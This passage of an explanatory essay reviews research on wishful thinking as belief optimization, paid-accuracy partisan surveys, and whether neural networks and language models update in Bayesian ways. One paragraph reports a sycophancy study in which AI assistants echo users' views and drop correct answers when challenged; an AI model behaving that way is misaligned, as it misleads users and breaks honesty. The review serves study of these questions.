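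The post's proposed mechanism is still untested, because it concerns people who refuse to think through bad futures, while these participants misjudged a pattern they had just seen. The experiments also are not evidence for or against the post's advice about therapy or running groups.

### Beliefs that make people best off

Wishful thinking might be a kind of optimization, with well-being as the objective instead of accuracy. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models it this way. People enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and suffer from dreading bad ones, so optimism makes them happier now, but it also leads to worse decisions. In the model, people hold the beliefs that maximize their average happiness over time, counting both effects.

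A simplified version of the machine example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.4 in a fault. If the operator's credence is c, dread costs 10c, and the worse decisions that come from an inaccurate credence cost 50(c − 0.4)²:

| Credence in a fault | Cost of dread | Cost of worse decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
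| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The best credence is 0.3. Some optimism is always worthwhile in this example, because lowering the credence slightly from its accurate value reduces dread while hardly affecting decisions. Moving from 0.4 to 0.39 reduces dread by 0.1 and adds only 0.005 in losses from worse decisions. If decisions mattered ten times as much, the best credence would be 0.39.

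The model limits self-deception. In the model, people can't believe in anything objectively impossible, such as winning a lottery without a ticket. They also have to act on their beliefs, so they can't enjoy the thought of being rich tomorrow while saving as if they won't be. Brunnermeier and Parker note in a set of slides that Bayes's rule still holds, so one can read the model as a theory of how people choose their priors. An operator who starts at 0.3 and then updates normally, as in the first example of this section, would fit the model well.

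If people form beliefs this way, forming beliefs is optimization in a very strong sense. But an accurate estimate still has to come first, as an input. The calculation above needed the figure of 0.4, the credence the evidence supports, to find the most comfortable credence. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process as hard-wired and unconscious, which explains why nobody notices the 0.4, but some process still has to respond to it.

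The model predicts that people will be less biased when errors cost more. Engelmann and colleagues tested this by raising the bonus for a correct answer, by as much as 200 times in the third and fourth experiments. In the first three experiments, wishful thinking didn't fall significantly. Participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder when the bonus was high, so they weren't ignoring the money.

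Distorting a belief might also take mental effort. If that effort limits the distortion much more than the bonus does, changing the bonus would make little difference. In their version of the model, which includes this effort, Engelmann and colleagues derive

wishful thinking = 2 × (anxiety × chance of harm × size of harm) ÷ (bonus + 2 × mental effort)

where each term is a number representing how much it matters to the person. Even if mental effort is so large that the bonus hardly matters, wishful thinking should still grow with the size of the harm. Yet when Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Average anxiety did rise, from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale.

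A higher bonus seemed to reduce wishful thinking for some people in the dot-counting task, where they had up to 40 seconds and could find the answer by working harder. The reduction was statistically significant among the 38% who said they sometimes counted the dots, but not among the 53% who never did. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking under either bonus. People chose whether to count, so those who did may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that money reduces the bias by getting people to collect better evidence.

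Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest a different model, in which self-deception has no drawbacks up to a limit set by the evidence and is impossible beyond it. This model fits their data better than one in which people trade off the comfort of self-deception against its drawbacks. It also resembles Brunnermeier and Parker's informal account of their own theory, in which people begin with optimistic beliefs and then restrain them by thinking harder when a lot is at stake. On either account, the optimism is more like a fixed tendency than the solution to an optimization problem, and people optimize when they decide how hard to look.

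### Paying partisans for correct answers

In surveys, Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts, such as whether the economy has improved under a particular president. Political loyalty may have distorted their beliefs, or they may be showing support for their party by giving answers they don't believe.

In two experiments reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues paid participants small amounts for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They conclude that partisan disagreement about facts "may be more illusory than real", and that people often recognize how little they know.

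Paying for "don't know" matters because a reward for correct answers alone doesn't stop people from cheering for their party when they have no idea. If a question has four possible answers that all seem equally likely to a respondent, the one that flatters their party has the same 25% chance of earning the reward as any other. If "don't know" pays 40% of the full reward, it pays more than a guess does on average, so the respondent has a reason to admit ignorance.

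Prior, Sood and Khanna, in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), found a similar effect with questions about the economy. In two national surveys, they offered some respondents money for correct answers and showed others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Both treatments significantly reduced partisan differences in the answers. Since the appeal worked without payment, some respondents may have treated the questions as requests for an opinion until they were asked to be accurate.

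These results are consistent with Brunnermeier and Parker's prediction that people will be less biased when bias harms them more, but that prediction is about beliefs, and the payments may have changed only what people said. This is more likely because the answers changed quickly, after respondents received money or an appeal rather than new evidence about the economy. But paid respondents may give the answer they expect the researchers to count as correct, without believing it, so neither set of answers directly measures belief.

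Cheering doesn't explain every case. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Simmons and Massey, which found that paying football fans up to $50 for accuracy did not correct their excessive optimism about their own team. The fans apparently believed their predictions, as the people awaiting a shock believed theirs. A bias is probably a belief if it survives a large payment for accuracy, and probably never was one if a small payment removes it.

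### What a network learns from its errors

With little data, lowering a network's training error, or loss, can conflict with generalizing to new cases, the aim that Demski emphasized. Suppose a network is trained on three alarms, all from faulty machines. It can reduce its training error to zero by giving a probability of 1 to a fault after every alarm. This would be overconfident on new machines, since the correct probability is 2/3. Three alarms will all come from faulty machines about 30% of the time, so this mistake would be common.

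With enough varied data, the conflict largely disappears. Suppose engineers train a network to predict coin flips, using a new coin each time whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After three heads in four flips, Bayes's rule gives 2/3 as the best prediction of heads on the next flip, not 3/4. A network that always answered 3/4 would have a higher average loss over many coins. Lowering the loss on a wide range of coins therefore pushes the network toward Bayesian answers, even though nobody programmed Bayes's rule into it.

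In *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-optimal Agents* (2020), Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on many random prediction and choice problems, all simple enough that the researchers could calculate the ideal answers. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents, and their internal states changed in ways similar to those of the ideal agents.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol produced by a process with a few hidden states. Someone who knew how the process worked could use Bayes's rule to update their credences in the hidden states after each symbol. If there are three states, each set of credences is a point in a triangle, and for one process the possible points form an intricate fractal.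 Shai and colleagues found that a linear function of the network's internal activity reproduced this fractal.

Training rewarded the network only for accurately predicting the next symbol. In another process, some different credences gave the same prediction for the next symbol and differed only in their predictions for later ones. The network still represented these credences differently, so it had learned more about the process than it needed for any single prediction, presumably because that information would help with later predictions.

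Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, investigated how a transformer produces these representations. A person applying Bayes's rule can update after each symbol in turn, but a transformer processes the symbols in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the first layer computes only a partial version of the Bayesian calculation, which later layers refine. They predicted many details of the network's internal structure by modifying the Bayesian equations to fit what the first layer can compute. These networks therefore do something close to Bayesian updating, but without working through the symbols one at a time.

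### Whether language models update coherently

The evidence for large language models is less favourable. These models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without further training, and several researchers had suggested that they do so by approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), using the requirement from radical probabilism that present credences equal the average of expected later ones. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.6, then generates the next few flips itself and predicts again, its later predictions should average 0.6. In three experiments, Falck and colleagues found that the models violated this requirement and that their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayes's rule implies.

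*Martingale Score* (He et al., 2025) applied the same requirement to reasoning. It compared language models' beliefs before and after the models reasoned about questions such as whether a future event would happen. If the reasoning were Bayesian, the initial belief would not predict which way the belief would move. But models that initially leaned toward "yes" tended to lean further that way after reasoning. This was common across models and types of question, and where the correct answers were known, models that did it more tended to be less accurate.

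Qiu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), studied how language models update their beliefs over several rounds. In their main task, a model recommended flights to a user and had to work out the user's preferences from the user's earlier choices. The models improved less from round to round than a Bayesian program or people did. Qiu and colleagues then trained models to imitate the Bayesian program's predictions, including the mistakes it made early on, when it had little information. The trained models became much better at recommending flights and also improved at other tasks, so the original failures didn't show that such networks can't update well.

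These results don't contradict the ones for small networks, because researchers tested those networks on the same kind of data they were trained on, where lowering the loss favours Bayesian answers. Language models learn from an enormous variety of text, and the tasks they face afterwards may be unlike most of it. Whether they respond proportionally to evidence in those tasks depends on how they generalize, which Demski said the loss function doesn't capture. The models tested in 2024 and 2025 are no longer the most capable, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

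There is less evidence about whether goals distort what trained models believe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that five AI assistants often gave answers that matched a user's views and sometimes abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it. The companies had trained these assistants partly on human ratings, and raters sometimes preferred an agreeable answer to a correct one. As with the partisan surveys, it is unclear whether the training changed the assistants' internal estimates of what is true or only the answers they give. To find out, researchers would need to compare an assistant's answers with its internal states, much as Shai and colleagues did for small networks whose ideal credences they could calculate.

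A formula that recovers Bayesian credences from a network's activity, even perfectly, shows only that the information is present. To show that the network uses the information, researchers would have to change the relevant activity and check that the network's predictions change accordingly.

Even a perfect match would not make the network an optimizer. Its training was optimization, but its settings then stay fixed while it reads an alarm and produces a probability of 2/3. Neither that answer nor the training loss shows whether the network calculated the probability directly or searched for it, just as the shared output of 0.667 did not distinguish the two earlier programs.
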